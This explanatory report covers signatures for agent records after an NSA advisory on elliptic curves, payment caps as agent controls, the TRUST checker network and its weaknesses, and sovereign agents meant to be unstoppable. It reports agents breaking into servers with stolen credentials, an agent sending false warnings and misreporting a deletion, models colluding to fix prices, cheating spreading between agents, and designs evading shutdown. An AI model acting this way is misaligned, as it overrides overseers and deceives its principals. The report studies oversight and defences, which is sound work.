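Names, attestations and logs all depend on digital signatures, and some of the most common signature schemes came into doubt in early December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA (the American electronic intelligence agency) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

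Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They urged organisations to move as soon as possible to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by a future quantum computer. Neither statement names a broken algorithm or describes the discoveries.

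Outsiders have had to infer the details from the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators of military and classified systems to look for, which includes elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits. An *elliptic curve* scheme derives a public key from a secret one by a calculation that should be infeasible to reverse. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Two of the most widely used signature schemes, P-256 and Ed25519, use curves of this size. He also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because nobody has announced a matching advance in quantum computers.

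The list has a more innocent explanation. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and longer keys, so the list might look the same even if there were no new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

Hurst's explanation does not account for why the guidance tolerates 2,048-bit keys for RSA, an older scheme, in some old systems but makes no such allowance for P-256. Experts rate the strength of a scheme in bits, where *n* bits means that an attacker needs about 2ⁿ steps. By the standard estimates, P-256 provides 128 bits and 2,048-bit RSA only 112, so breaking P-256 should take about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as much work. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, suggests that the agency may know of old software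 that can handle only the shorter RSA keys. But he also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys when certificate authorities use them to issue certificates, but will keep trusting 2,048-bit RSA keys in the same role. Google would have little reason to do that unless it believed P-256 was now the weaker of the two.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that 256-bit curves have lost some of their strength. The public does not know how much an attack would cost, and that cost determines which systems are at risk. A forgery that costs $10 million would threaten a central bank but not a hotel booking.

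Few people who know whether the signatures behind these standards are sound can discuss it. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, they are sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a first look at future findings. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack before people can defend themselves. But the secrecy is awkward for standards that are supposed to let anyone check a record, because for now the public must take the word of one agency and a few companies.

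### What the advances mean for signed records

The chain of fingerprints is probably safe. The NSA's list contains no hash functions, and a forger who could compute someone's secret key still could not alter the hotel payment without changing the final fingerprint.

The signatures are more vulnerable. An attacker who could compute the travel company's secret key from its public key could pose as its agent and sign false records in its name. The company could also disown a genuine record by claiming someone had forged it, which would undermine the purpose of tying an agent to a responsible person.

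Each standard is exposed in a different place. ANS relies on the certificate system that Chrome is already changing, TRACE relies on keys inside chips, and Stone's draft specifies Ed25519. The blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs that the Advanced AI Society favours may also be affected. Garrett reasons that if Ed25519 is weak, the curve that Bitcoin uses probably is too, and the NSA's list includes *pairing-based cryptography*, on which many compact zero-knowledge proofs depend.

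The company can protect all its old records with one new signature. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier ones, so it only has to sign the latest with a stronger scheme. It must do this before forgery becomes practical. After that, an outsider could not tell the real chain from a false one made with the stolen key, unless someone such as the insurer had kept a copy of a fingerprint from before forgery was practical.

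### Replacing the signature schemes

The intended replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations have to replace more than the keys. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, identify network protocols, software libraries, security hardware, certificate systems and applications as things that must change. For the travel company, the work would go roughly like this:

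1. List every place where the agent, its certificates and its logs use a signature.
2. Update the software at both ends, so that the agent can make ML-DSA signatures and the hotel can check them.
3. Create new keys, obtain new certificates and publish them under the agent's name.
4. Sign the latest fingerprint of each old log with a new key.
5. Get the hotel and everyone else to stop accepting the old keys.

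People tend to neglect the last step, but Valsorda stresses that authentication is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. If the hotel's software accepts both kinds of signature, a forger will use the old kind. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, he recommends RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap.

An American executive order from June set deadlines of 2031 for new signatures on the most important systems and 2035 for finishing the move. Those dates now look too late. On 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up aggressively, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a tighter timetable.

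Hardware will probably take longest. Garrett writes that most *trusted platform modules*, a common type of security chip, support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 if they are more than a couple of years old. Switching such a chip to RSA makes each signature much slower. He estimates that extracting a key from one costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, which he does not know, a weak key inside the chip might still be safer than a strong key on a disk. The owner may eventually have to buy new machines.

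The new signatures are also bigger. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. A trillion of them would fill about 2.4 petabytes, compared with 64 terabytes for Ed25519. Signing a whole session once instead of signing each action would avoid most of the extra storage, but outsiders could not check the session until it ended.

ML-DSA could have weaknesses of its own. It is newer than the schemes it replaces and cryptographers have studied it less, so Schneier expected AI to find more flaws in it. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The company said the results had no practical consequences for security today but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice concerned. NIST examined the results and remains confident in its standards. Valsorda finds the results reassuring,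 because the AI companies have evidently been attacking the new schemes and this was the best they found.

A sensible precaution is to make the scheme easy to change again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to make such changes as the real measure of readiness. A record could also carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

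A changeover is easier when somebody can enforce it. Chrome's timetable gives certificate authorities about a week to stop issuing from P-256 keys, and they will probably comply because so many people use Chrome. No one has comparable power over everybody who runs an agent or checks its records. The ANS committee can publish a new version of the specification, but each hotel, bank and hobbyist will decide when to install it.

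## Payment systems as a point of control

Banks and card networks can impose a rule on everyone who pays through them, whereas nobody can make every business and hobbyist install a new standard. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, September 2025) argues that this makes payments a practical place to control agents. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations, and the article appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank staff publish their own views rather than Bank policy.

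Denton starts from the problem that an agent spread across several cloud services may have no single off switch. Governments can restrict the chips that companies need to train powerful models, but a finished model can still become much more capable when somebody gives it new tools. Money is an especially useful tool because an agent could use it to hire people for jobs it can't do itself, rent computers to run copies of itself or buy advertising to sway public opinion.

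Chips are a workable target for regulators because they are easy to count and detect, and the few companies that supply them can refuse a buyer. Denton thinks payments have the same qualities. Most pass through a small number of banks and payment networks, which already identify customers, look for money laundering and block people under sanctions. Extending these controls to agents would be easier than creating new ones. Regulators could also relax the rules later if their fears proved exaggerated, and it is easier to restore an agent's access than to recover money it has spent.

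His suggestions include registering the wallets that agents control, capping their spending, flagging unusual payments and preparing to cut agents off in an emergency. These rules would not apply to people's own accounts. He leaves open who would be in charge, but mentions central banks, consumer regulators and a new authority as possibilities.

Denton thinks cutting off payments could serve as a kill switch. Most failures need a less drastic measure. In one of his examples, a journalist's shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A $20 spending limit would have prevented the purchase without involving a regulator.

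### Limits on a card

The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) launched a credit card for agents in May. The customer connects an agent to a virtual card with its own number, sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. By default, the agent has no access to the customer's main card number.

When the agent tries to pay, the shop sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. If the payment would exceed the limit, the request fails and the shop keeps the goods. The agent cannot get round this by rewriting its own instructions, because the check runs on somebody else's computers.

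Visa also checks purchases within its network. Lobo (2025), a Visa risk executive, explains in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* that if a customer tells an agent to buy certain shoes for no more than $100, the network compares the purchase with that instruction as it happens. Lobo also says that each agent gets a *token*, a substitute card number that only that agent can use. A bank should therefore be able to block one agent and leave the customer's card working. Visa also labels agents' payments so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, customers can restrict the types of shop as well as the amount.

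Robinhood says only the customer controls the card's spending limit. However, a bank or card network can refuse a payment the customer has allowed, for example because it suspects fraud, and the customer cannot simply overrule it. A government can also order the bank to refuse a payment.

These limits apply only to the card. Visa's terms for a similar business product state that its controls work only for payments made with Visa-branded cards through Visa's network. An agent that also has the password to its owner's online bank could still spend money there.

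### Limits in a smart-contract wallet

The second design puts the money in a smart contract. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a restricted one. Suppose the traveller allows her agent to spend $100 a day, only at a railway and a hotel, until Friday. The agent uses its key to sign an $80 payment to the hotel. The contract then checks four things:

1. The signature came from the agent's key.
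2. The hotel is on the list of permitted recipients.
3. The $80 and whatever the agent has already spent that day come to no more than $100.
4. The key has not expired.

If any check fails, the money stays where it is. No bank takes part in the decision.

MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, offers the parts for such an arrangement. In an example from its documentation, Alice lets Bob spend up to 10 USDC within seven days. USDC is a *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar. Other small contracts from MetaMask can restrict the recipients or renew the allowance at regular intervals. In *ERC-7715*, Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024) propose a common format for any application to ask a wallet for limited permissions, which the user could approve or later revoke. They acknowledge that users must still trust the wallet software to enforce the limits.

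Whoever holds the main key can raise the limit by issuing a new permission. Wallet makers can add a further check. CryptoSlate's *MetaMask just gave AI agents a DeFi wallet with a leash* describes a wallet that by default requires a person to confirm any increase with a second proof of identity. Users can switch to "Beast Mode", which interrupts them less.

| | Card | Smart-contract wallet |
|---|---|---|
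| Who sets the agent's cap? | The customer | The holder of the main key |
| Who enforces it? | The bank and card network | A program on a blockchain |
| Who can raise it? | The customer, within the bank's own limits | The holder of the main key |
| Who can block a payment the owner wants? | The bank, the network or a government acting through them | Nobody within the wallet, though a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the coins |

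The card and the smart-contract wallet both protect an owner from a faulty or hijacked agent. Only the card does much to protect anyone else from a malicious owner, because the owner of a smart-contract wallet could raise its spending limit.

### The largest possible loss

If every agent spends its full allowance until somebody notices, the loss is:

number of agents × daily cap × days until someone notices

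Suppose a company has 200 agents, each capped at $100 a day, the amount Buterin suggests for a personal wallet. If the company takes three days to notice a fault, it can lose $60,000.

| Change | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × $100 × 3 | $60,000 |
| Half as many agents | 100 × $100 × 3 | $30,000 |
| Half the cap | 200 × $50 × 3 | $30,000 |
| Half the time | 200 × $100 × 1.5 | $30,000 |
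| All three | 100 × $50 × 1.5 | $7,500 |

Halving any of the three factors saves the same amount, but the side effects differ. Running half as many agents may mean getting half as much work done. Noticing faults sooner doesn't block legitimate purchases, but somebody has to watch the payments. The delay can also grow far more than the other two factors. Services Australia waited 83 days to hear about its breach, and in that time the same 200 agents could have spent $1.66 million.

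A lower cap rules out particular purchases. Robinhood suggests having an agent buy a dog toy for up to $30, cake ingredients for up to $50, or sought-after trainers once their price falls below $300. A $100 cap would normally block the trainers and allow the other two. A $50 cap would also block Lobo's $100 shoes but still allow the toy and the ingredients, though not on the same day if both cost the maximum.

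Different agents can have different caps. Papper notes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that $10 is plenty for an agent trying out online services that cost a few cents each. If 190 of the company's agents only buy data, it can cap them at $10 each and the other ten at $300 each. The largest three-day loss then falls from $60,000 to $14,700, and the ten agents with the higher cap can now buy the trainers.

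The formula assumes that the allowance builds up evenly. If it resets at midnight, agents that go wrong at 11 p.m. on Monday and run until 11 p.m. on Thursday have four daily allowances to spend, so the company could lose $80,000. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, would cap the loss at $60,000.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed a cap. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) explains that several payments may each pass the check before any of them reduces the allowance. If an agent has $20 left and makes five payments of $15 at once, all five could go through, totalling $75. A smart contract avoids this because the blockchain processes its payments one after another. InfoQ also notes that simple caps cannot express rules about a series of payments, such as a ban on paying two suppliers for the same thing within an hour.

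### How agents pay in late 2026

Many of the newer payment tools use x402, an open standard that began at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and now belongs to a Linux Foundation project. It is named after 402, a web status code that means "Payment Required" and long went largely unused. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price and where to send the money. The agent pays and repeats its request with proof of payment. A separate service verifies the payment, and the site sends the data.

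Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about one in five websites, is building tools for both the agents that pay and the websites that charge them. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes a service that lets website owners charge agents for each request, sometimes less than a cent. The buyer needs no account with the seller. Stablecoin payments can't be reversed through a chargeback, as disputed card payments can, so a spending cap set in advance matters more than it does with a card.

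Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026), published on 30 September, names Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits among the first businesses charging agents this way. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the trial is open only to eligible American buyers and sellers, and that Cloudflare plans a wide release by early 2027.

Cloudflare's wallets for agents are at an earlier stage. When Cloudflare announced them in August, users could only reserve a name. Owners will be able to set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment, and raise the limit when an agent needs more. The wallets will hold stablecoins, but agents will reach them through a Cloudflare account, so the arrangement may be closer to a bank account than to a smart contract that only its owner controls.

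Agents already trade shares on a larger scale. Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents since May, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account each day, but many may be price checks and other research. The company also introduced agents in its app for people with no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access to these that week, whereas Robinhood said they would be available "soon" to eligible American customers.

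Each trading agent can use only the money in a separate account. Customers approve every trade by default but can turn approval off. A trading agent can lose money without buying anything forbidden, so the amount in the account is a better guide to the possible loss than a limit on each trade. Roberts also says that many agents could rush into or out of the same investment. Each agent could stay within its limits while together they caused harm, as in the Santander researchers' lending simulation.

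It is unclear who would be liable. In May, Robinhood told customers that if they connect their own agents, they assume all the risk and the company does not supervise those agents. The customer is easy to identify, but a novice who ticked a box at sign-up may not understand the agent well enough to meet the tracing condition.

### Harm that costs nothing

Agents can do serious damage without spending money. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and with computing power that OpenAI was already paying for, so a spending cap would probably have made no difference. Ash, the OpenClaw agent, sent its contacts a false emergency warning for free.

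Denton claims only that agents without access to finance cannot act "at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. The attack on Hugging Face was large enough to make even this limited claim look too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that agents need money to hire people, rent servers or buy advertising, and that someone usually pays for the computers they run on. Payment controls can restrict those activities, but passwords and network restrictions have to cover the ones that don't require money.

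### Payments outside the banking system

An agent could also use cryptocurrency to avoid banks. Denton replies that most hiring and purchasing still depends on the regulated financial system, and that people usually need an exchange to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. He expects even decentralised networks to become concentrated around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which governments could then regulate.

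The new payment tools weaken the first two replies. If an agent can earn stablecoins and spend them directly on data or on access to AI models, it has less need to convert them. But Cloudflare's system supports the third reply, because it uses Circle's USDC, Coinbase's network and Cloudflare's own gateway, and any of the three companies could become a point of control.

Those companies would still have to know whom to block. In *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, Roberts (2026) notes that users can remain pseudonymous, although a seller can insist on a verified agent. Even on a card network, an agent that types in its owner's ordinary card number may look like the owner. Stricter rules would give people more reason to disguise their agents.

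Denton points out that enforcement does not have to be perfect, because making unwanted payments harder is often enough. That is probably true of a careless owner's agent, which will use whatever payment method is easiest. The point is less reassuring when the threat is a determined criminal or an agent built to hold its own money.

### Power over lawful spending

A bank that can block payments by a fraudster's agent can also block payments by an unpopular campaign group's agent, even if the group has broken no law. The group may not be able to find out why its payments stopped. A block could also affect many people it was not aimed at, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

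Denton's answer is to restrict agents while leaving people free to manage their own money. This is a good answer at present, because someone whose agent loses access can usually make payments themselves, but it becomes weaker as people delegate more. A small business that relies on agents to pay hundreds of suppliers could fail before it found enough staff to take over. Denton himself expects human and agent activity to become harder to tell apart.

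Blocking a single agent's token would do less harm than freezing its owner's account. A further safeguard might be to have a bank's block on an agent's payments expire after a few days unless an independent body renews it. The bank could still act immediately in an emergency, and the owner would know when to expect a decision.

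## Networks of independent checkers

A bank that screens an agent's payments can also block lawful ones, because it alone makes the decision. If many separate checkers vote instead, no single checker can approve or refuse an action. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a network, whose approval an agent would need before moving money, deleting files, e-mailing outsiders or running arbitrary code. Somebody still runs the agent and can switch it off, because only the checking is decentralised.

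### From a task to a verdict

TRUST began as a way to check the written reasoning of AI models, because a model can reach the right answer for bad reasons. Huang and colleagues give the example of two models that score a 58-year-old patient's risk of stroke. Both reach the correct score of 2, so a check of the answer alone would pass both. But one model compares the patient's weight with an age limit, skips a second age rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though the notes state it outright.

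The network checks the reasoning in five stages:

1. Software breaks the work into a graph, a set of parts with lines showing which part depends on which. The parts sit on five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. For a trip to Paris, the goal might be "travel and two nights for under £500", a strategy "take the train", and an operation the sum £95 + £240.
2. Each part goes to a suitable type of checker. Ordinary programs check sums and formats, language models check routine reasoning, and human experts judge the hard or high-stakes parts.
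3. A random draw picks a panel for each part. Every checker has put down a deposit, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of selection.
4. Each checker submits a fingerprint of their vote mixed with a random number. When voting closes, the checkers reveal their votes and a smart contract confirms that they match the fingerprints. Nobody can wait to see the other votes and copy them.
5. A part passes if the checkers who approve it hold at least 66% of the panel's deposits. The work as a whole passes if enough parts do, including every part on the path from the goal to the answer.

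When several agents work together, a second graph shows the messages between them, which helps trace a mistake to its source. Suppose one agent misreads a fare of €95 as £95, a second adds it to the hotel bill, and a third approves the total. The first agent caused the fault, the second inherited it, and the third was negligent. Huang and colleagues report that this method found the source of a failure 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods.

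To protect the submitter's secrets, each checker sees only one part of the work and the parts it directly depends on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checkers may miss an error spread over several parts. This is a bigger problem for agents than for exam questions. For example, checkers could miss a leak of salary data through a shared folder if each saw only one of the steps.

Deposits also give wealthy participants more power. Anyone holding more than 34% of a panel's deposits can block a part, and anyone holding 66% can pass it alone. Huang and colleagues suggest capping deposits, but a rich participant could try to evade the cap by registering under several names.

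### Paying checkers to agree

Checkers earn money when their vote matches the panel's verdict. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, a match earns 6 units. A checker who votes the other way loses 8 units with a probability between 35% and 50%, depending on their record. At the higher probability, an honest human expert who is wrong 30% of the time would average:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote

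A vote can match the other checkers' votes and still be wrong. A checker who alone notices a hidden danger would lose 2.8 to 4 units on average by reporting it, but would earn 6 by approving the action with everyone else.

A checker can also profit by approving everything without looking. In an earlier paper, also called *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimate that 70–85% of the parts that checkers see are correct. If the figure is 80% and the panel usually reaches the right verdict, such a checker would average 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4 units, more than the honest expert. The proof that malicious checkers lose money does not cover this case, because it assumes that they always vote wrongly.

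The proposed remedy for checkers who approve work without examining it is to plant parts with known errors and look for checkers whose approval rate stays the same however hard the part is. This should catch many of them if the planted errors look like real ones. Checkers would probably be more tempted to approve blindly when reviewing agents' actions, because harmful actions are rare and blind approval would nearly always match the verdict.

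### What the experiments measured

The 2025 paper contains most of the detailed experiments. In the main one, Huang and colleagues used 200 exam questions with answers in which each step had already been marked right or wrong. They measured how often different checkers judged the reasoning correctly, then flipped some votes to imitate dishonest checkers.

| Method | No votes flipped | 20% of votes flipped |
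|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Majority vote of several models | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Best single model | 67.7% | 60.5% |

TRUST did best in both conditions, but by a small margin. Huang and colleagues write that its advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but in their results its lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0. With a fifth of the votes flipped, TRUST's score varied by about 3.8 points between runs, so the remaining lead could be noise.

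A second test measured favouritism. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's, which is good evidence against letting a model check itself. However, the TRUST network, which removed this bias, judged 34.1% of cases correctly, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B.

In a third test, fifteen doctoral students in computer science checked ten school-level maths problems. Huang and colleagues scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. TRUST scored 0.89, people working without it 0.77, and the best single models 0.50. When software cut the reasoning into random or fixed-length pieces, the score fell to 0.40. How the reasoning is split therefore seems to matter as much as the voting, though ten problems are too few to establish the size of the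 effect.

All the models in these tests had 20 billion parameters or fewer, and today's best models are far stronger. The accuracy figures are probably out of date, and the tests do not show whether the network would still outperform a strong model working alone.

### The part for agents is mostly a design

Huang and colleagues report only summary results for agents' actions. On WebArena and AgentBench, two collections of computer tasks, approval by the network cut harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the agents completed slightly more tasks. Approval added 8.3% to the cost and an average delay of 0.34 seconds. This would be excellent value, but the white paper does not identify the agents or their checkers, or define what counted as harmful, so the results are weak evidence.

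The average delay of 0.34 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Huang and colleagues estimate that a check by programs and models takes about 7.5 seconds, and one involving people takes one to five minutes. The delay could average 0.34 seconds if only about one action in 22 went through the 7.5-second check. They allow 2.1 seconds for building the graph, but they wrote in 2025 that a general-purpose model could take 30 to 90 seconds for each of the five steps involved.

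People account for nearly all of the cost. Huang and colleagues estimate that a single check costs up to 1 cent for a program, 1 to 10 cents for a model and $1 to $10 for a human expert. Suppose a booking has 20 parts. One program checks each of 13 parts, five models check each of another six, and five people check the last one. The checks would cost between $5 and $53 in total, with people accounting for 94% of that. This is too much for a hotel booking but might be reasonable for a large transfer.

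The software that enforces approval is unfinished too. The white paper includes an illustrative smart contract that requires two approvers for a sensitive action. The contract counts the addresses it is given, but does not check that they are different or that their owners approved the action. A working version would need signatures.

Whoever runs the agent can usually remove the approval software, a deeper problem that Mavračić's portable rules share. The network could bind a dishonest operator only if someone else insisted on its approval, as a bank would by refusing payments without it.

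### Independent mistakes and shared ones

The case for a network rests on its checkers making different mistakes. Suppose five checkers each miss a bad action 10% of the time, and their misses are independent. A majority misses it only if at least three do:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

There are ten ways to choose which three of the five checkers miss a bad action, and five ways to choose which four do. The panel misses about 0.9% of bad actions, less than a tenth as many as one checker.

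Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. In 5% of cases everyone misses together. In the other 95%, each checker misses independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps their individual total at 10%. A majority of them then misses about 0.13% of those cases, so the panel's total is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

The panel misses 5.1%, almost six times as many as before, although no individual checker has got worse.

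| Number of checkers | All misses independent | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding checkers cannot bring the last column below 5%. Requiring four approvals out of five would not help either, because all five checkers approve in those cases.

Checkers built on the same model are likely to share blind spots. They learned from the same data, so they lack the same knowledge, and hidden text that fools one copy will often fool the others. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same public text. Three model families already power nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey, so a network of a hundred checkers might use only three different model families.

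The exam experiment gives weak evidence of this. If the five models that Huang and colleagues name as single checkers had made independent mistakes, a majority of them would have been right about 74% of the time. The reported accuracy of majority voting was 68.7%, one percentage point above the best model. Some questions may have been hard for every model, which would affect a panel in the same way as a shared blind spot.

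Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics assumes errors are independent, and they recommend using different model families. Their main safety theorem also puts an upper bound on the chance that the network rejects sound work. When an action is dangerous, the chance that the network wrongly approves it matters more.

An agent can also change its plan and resubmit after the network refuses an action. If each attempt at the same bad action goes to a new panel and has a 0.9% chance of approval, ten attempts have about an 8% chance of succeeding and a hundred have about 58%. The network would need to limit retries and send repeated refusals to a person.

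### Separating the power to make rules, act and judge

TRUST spreads the job of judging among many checkers. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, is more concerned with one agent doing several jobs. Ruan uses "logic monopoly" for an agent that plans, carries out and evaluates its own work, and the paper proposes giving these powers to three separate bodies.

A legislative body would write a task's limits into smart contracts. An executive agent would do the work inside a sealed area of a chip. A judicial body would check the output before anyone released it or the agent did anything irreversible. Disputes would go to a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), a group that makes decisions through rules and votes on a blockchain. For the Paris trip, the booking agent could not raise the £500 limit or decide for itself whether the hotel was suitable.

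The "Agents of Chaos" experiment, which Ruan cites as evidence, illustrates the problem. A separate judge with access to the online mailbox could have caught Ash's false report of a deleted e-mail at once.

Separate bodies are not necessarily independent. If the bodies that write the rule, take the action and give the verdict all use the same model, one misunderstanding can affect all three. A judge can also correctly apply a bad rule, as the local check did in the Santander researchers' lending simulation.

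Ruan works for the NetX Foundation and proposes NetX's own platform and token as the solution. The main example, a system for settling payments between countries, exists only as a design. Ruan also accepts that the proposal needs more theory about when people affected by a DAO's decisions would have reason to accept them. This gap is substantial because many DAOs give more votes to people who hold more tokens.

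### Stopping the checkers from colluding

Besides agreeing by accident because of shared blind spots, models might cooperate on purpose. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market in which agents had to maximise profits and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels and fix minimum prices, though nobody had told them to. Choosing checkers from different companies would therefore not rule out collusion, particularly if the checkers earn money by agreeing.

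Cheating can also spread between agents. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on maths problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating spread quickly to others. Another group of agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools. Checkers need the power to stop bad actions as well as the ability to recognise them.

In September 2026 Vitalik Buterin argued that methods for making collusion harder in blockchain governance could be adapted to stop powerful models from jointly getting round human oversight, according to Haberler's *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* (2026).

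*Engineering Security Through Coordination Problems*, one of his older essays, explains a principle that could support this. Large groups find it hard to act together because their members have to agree and trust each other. A good design puts this difficulty in the way of rule-breakers. On a blockchain, each user's software rejects entries that break the rules, so a cheat has to persuade many people to change their software. On a platform with one operator, the operator can change the rules at will, and the users must all agree to leave at the same time.

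Applied to AI oversight, the principle suggests that bypassing a safeguard should require many models to cooperate, while a single model or person should be able to raise the alarm. Checkers should have few ways to communicate privately, and reporting a conspiracy should be rewarded more than joining it. TRUST instead rewards checkers for matching the majority, which gives a lone dissenter a reason to go along with it.

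Secret ballots are another defence. If voters cannot prove how they voted, a briber cannot tell whether they voted as agreed. TRUST keeps votes secret only until voting closes. Revealing them afterwards lets the network hold checkers to account, but also lets a briber check how they voted. A network could hide individual votes permanently, but it would then need another way to find careless checkers.

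It is unclear how well anti-collusion methods would work on AI models. These methods exploit the separate interests of human conspirators, who may betray one another. Copies of one model may have the same goals and predict each other's choices without communicating, in which case there is no bargain to disrupt. The methods look more promising for models that differ in training and goals.

A year earlier, as ForkLog reported, Buterin had recommended an open market of competing AI models evaluated by a human jury, instead of giving one AI system control of a blockchain's governance. He argued that variety among the models and rewards for finding faults would help people correct problems quickly. The jury matters because it can notice when all the models agree and are wrong.

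### Where people remain

In TRUST, people set the policies that agents must follow, judge the hardest 5–10% of parts and settle appeals. But when human checkers fall behind, Huang and colleagues would pass simpler parts to language models and, in lower-stakes uses, let an application proceed on the machines' verdict while people finish their review. Proceeding before the review ends would not work for an irreversible payment, because people could not undo it afterwards.

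Human panels may also be poor checkers. Huang and colleagues assume that honest experts are wrong 30% of the time and that up to one in ten experts is malicious, so at worst each vote has a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) of being correct. Their rule needs four correct votes out of five. They calculate that a panel would achieve this 84.7% of the time, but their own formula gives about 39%. On these assumptions, a panel would approve only about 7% of faulty steps, which is fairly safe, but it would also refuse 61% of sound ones, and people would soon look for a way round it.

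*CAIRN (2026)* describes a different system for coordinating agents, which records a graph of each finding and the new task it led to. Its developers read 16 of these graphs by hand. Such a graph could help people use their time better by letting them go straight to the disputed step and see what depended on it.

Whether approval by machines counts as human control depends on the rest of the system. The network could help meet the tracking condition if its checkers refuse actions for the reasons that matter to people. Voting alone does not meet the tracing condition, because a checker that sees one fragment cannot understand the whole action, and the fault-finding graph leads to an agent instead of a responsible person. If five anonymous checkers approve a disastrous payment, no single checker is clearly responsible.

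Buterin is wary of handing such decisions entirely to machines. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him calling rule by AI "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". But he welcomes AI as an aid to people who don't have time for every decision.

The traveller could use a network of checkers in that way. She would set the limits, know roughly how often the network makes mistakes, receive the cases on which the checkers disagree, and be able to stop the agent however they voted. The network would then help her control the agent, much as a spending cap does. If she had merely accepted it as an app's default setting, and nobody else understood what it could miss, no one would be in control of the agent, even with many checkers.

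## Agents designed so that nobody can switch them off

OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the owner of an OpenClaw agent can unplug the computer, and a network of checkers still leaves an operator in charge. Some developers want to build agents with no such person in control. A *sovereign agent* holds its own keys and money on infrastructure that no single party can shut down. It relies on the same sealed chips and blockchains that others use to keep agents accountable.

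### How the developer and the host lose control

The developer of an ordinary hosted agent can stop it by withdrawing its passwords or changing its program, and the company that owns the computer it runs on can delete it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes three technologies that weaken both forms of control.

A trusted execution environment can create the agent's secret keys and keep them inside. Neither the developer nor the computer's owner ever sees the keys, so neither can spend the agent's money or sign in its name.

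A smart contract can hold the agent's money, and after launch nobody, not even its author, can change the contract unless the author built in a way to do so.

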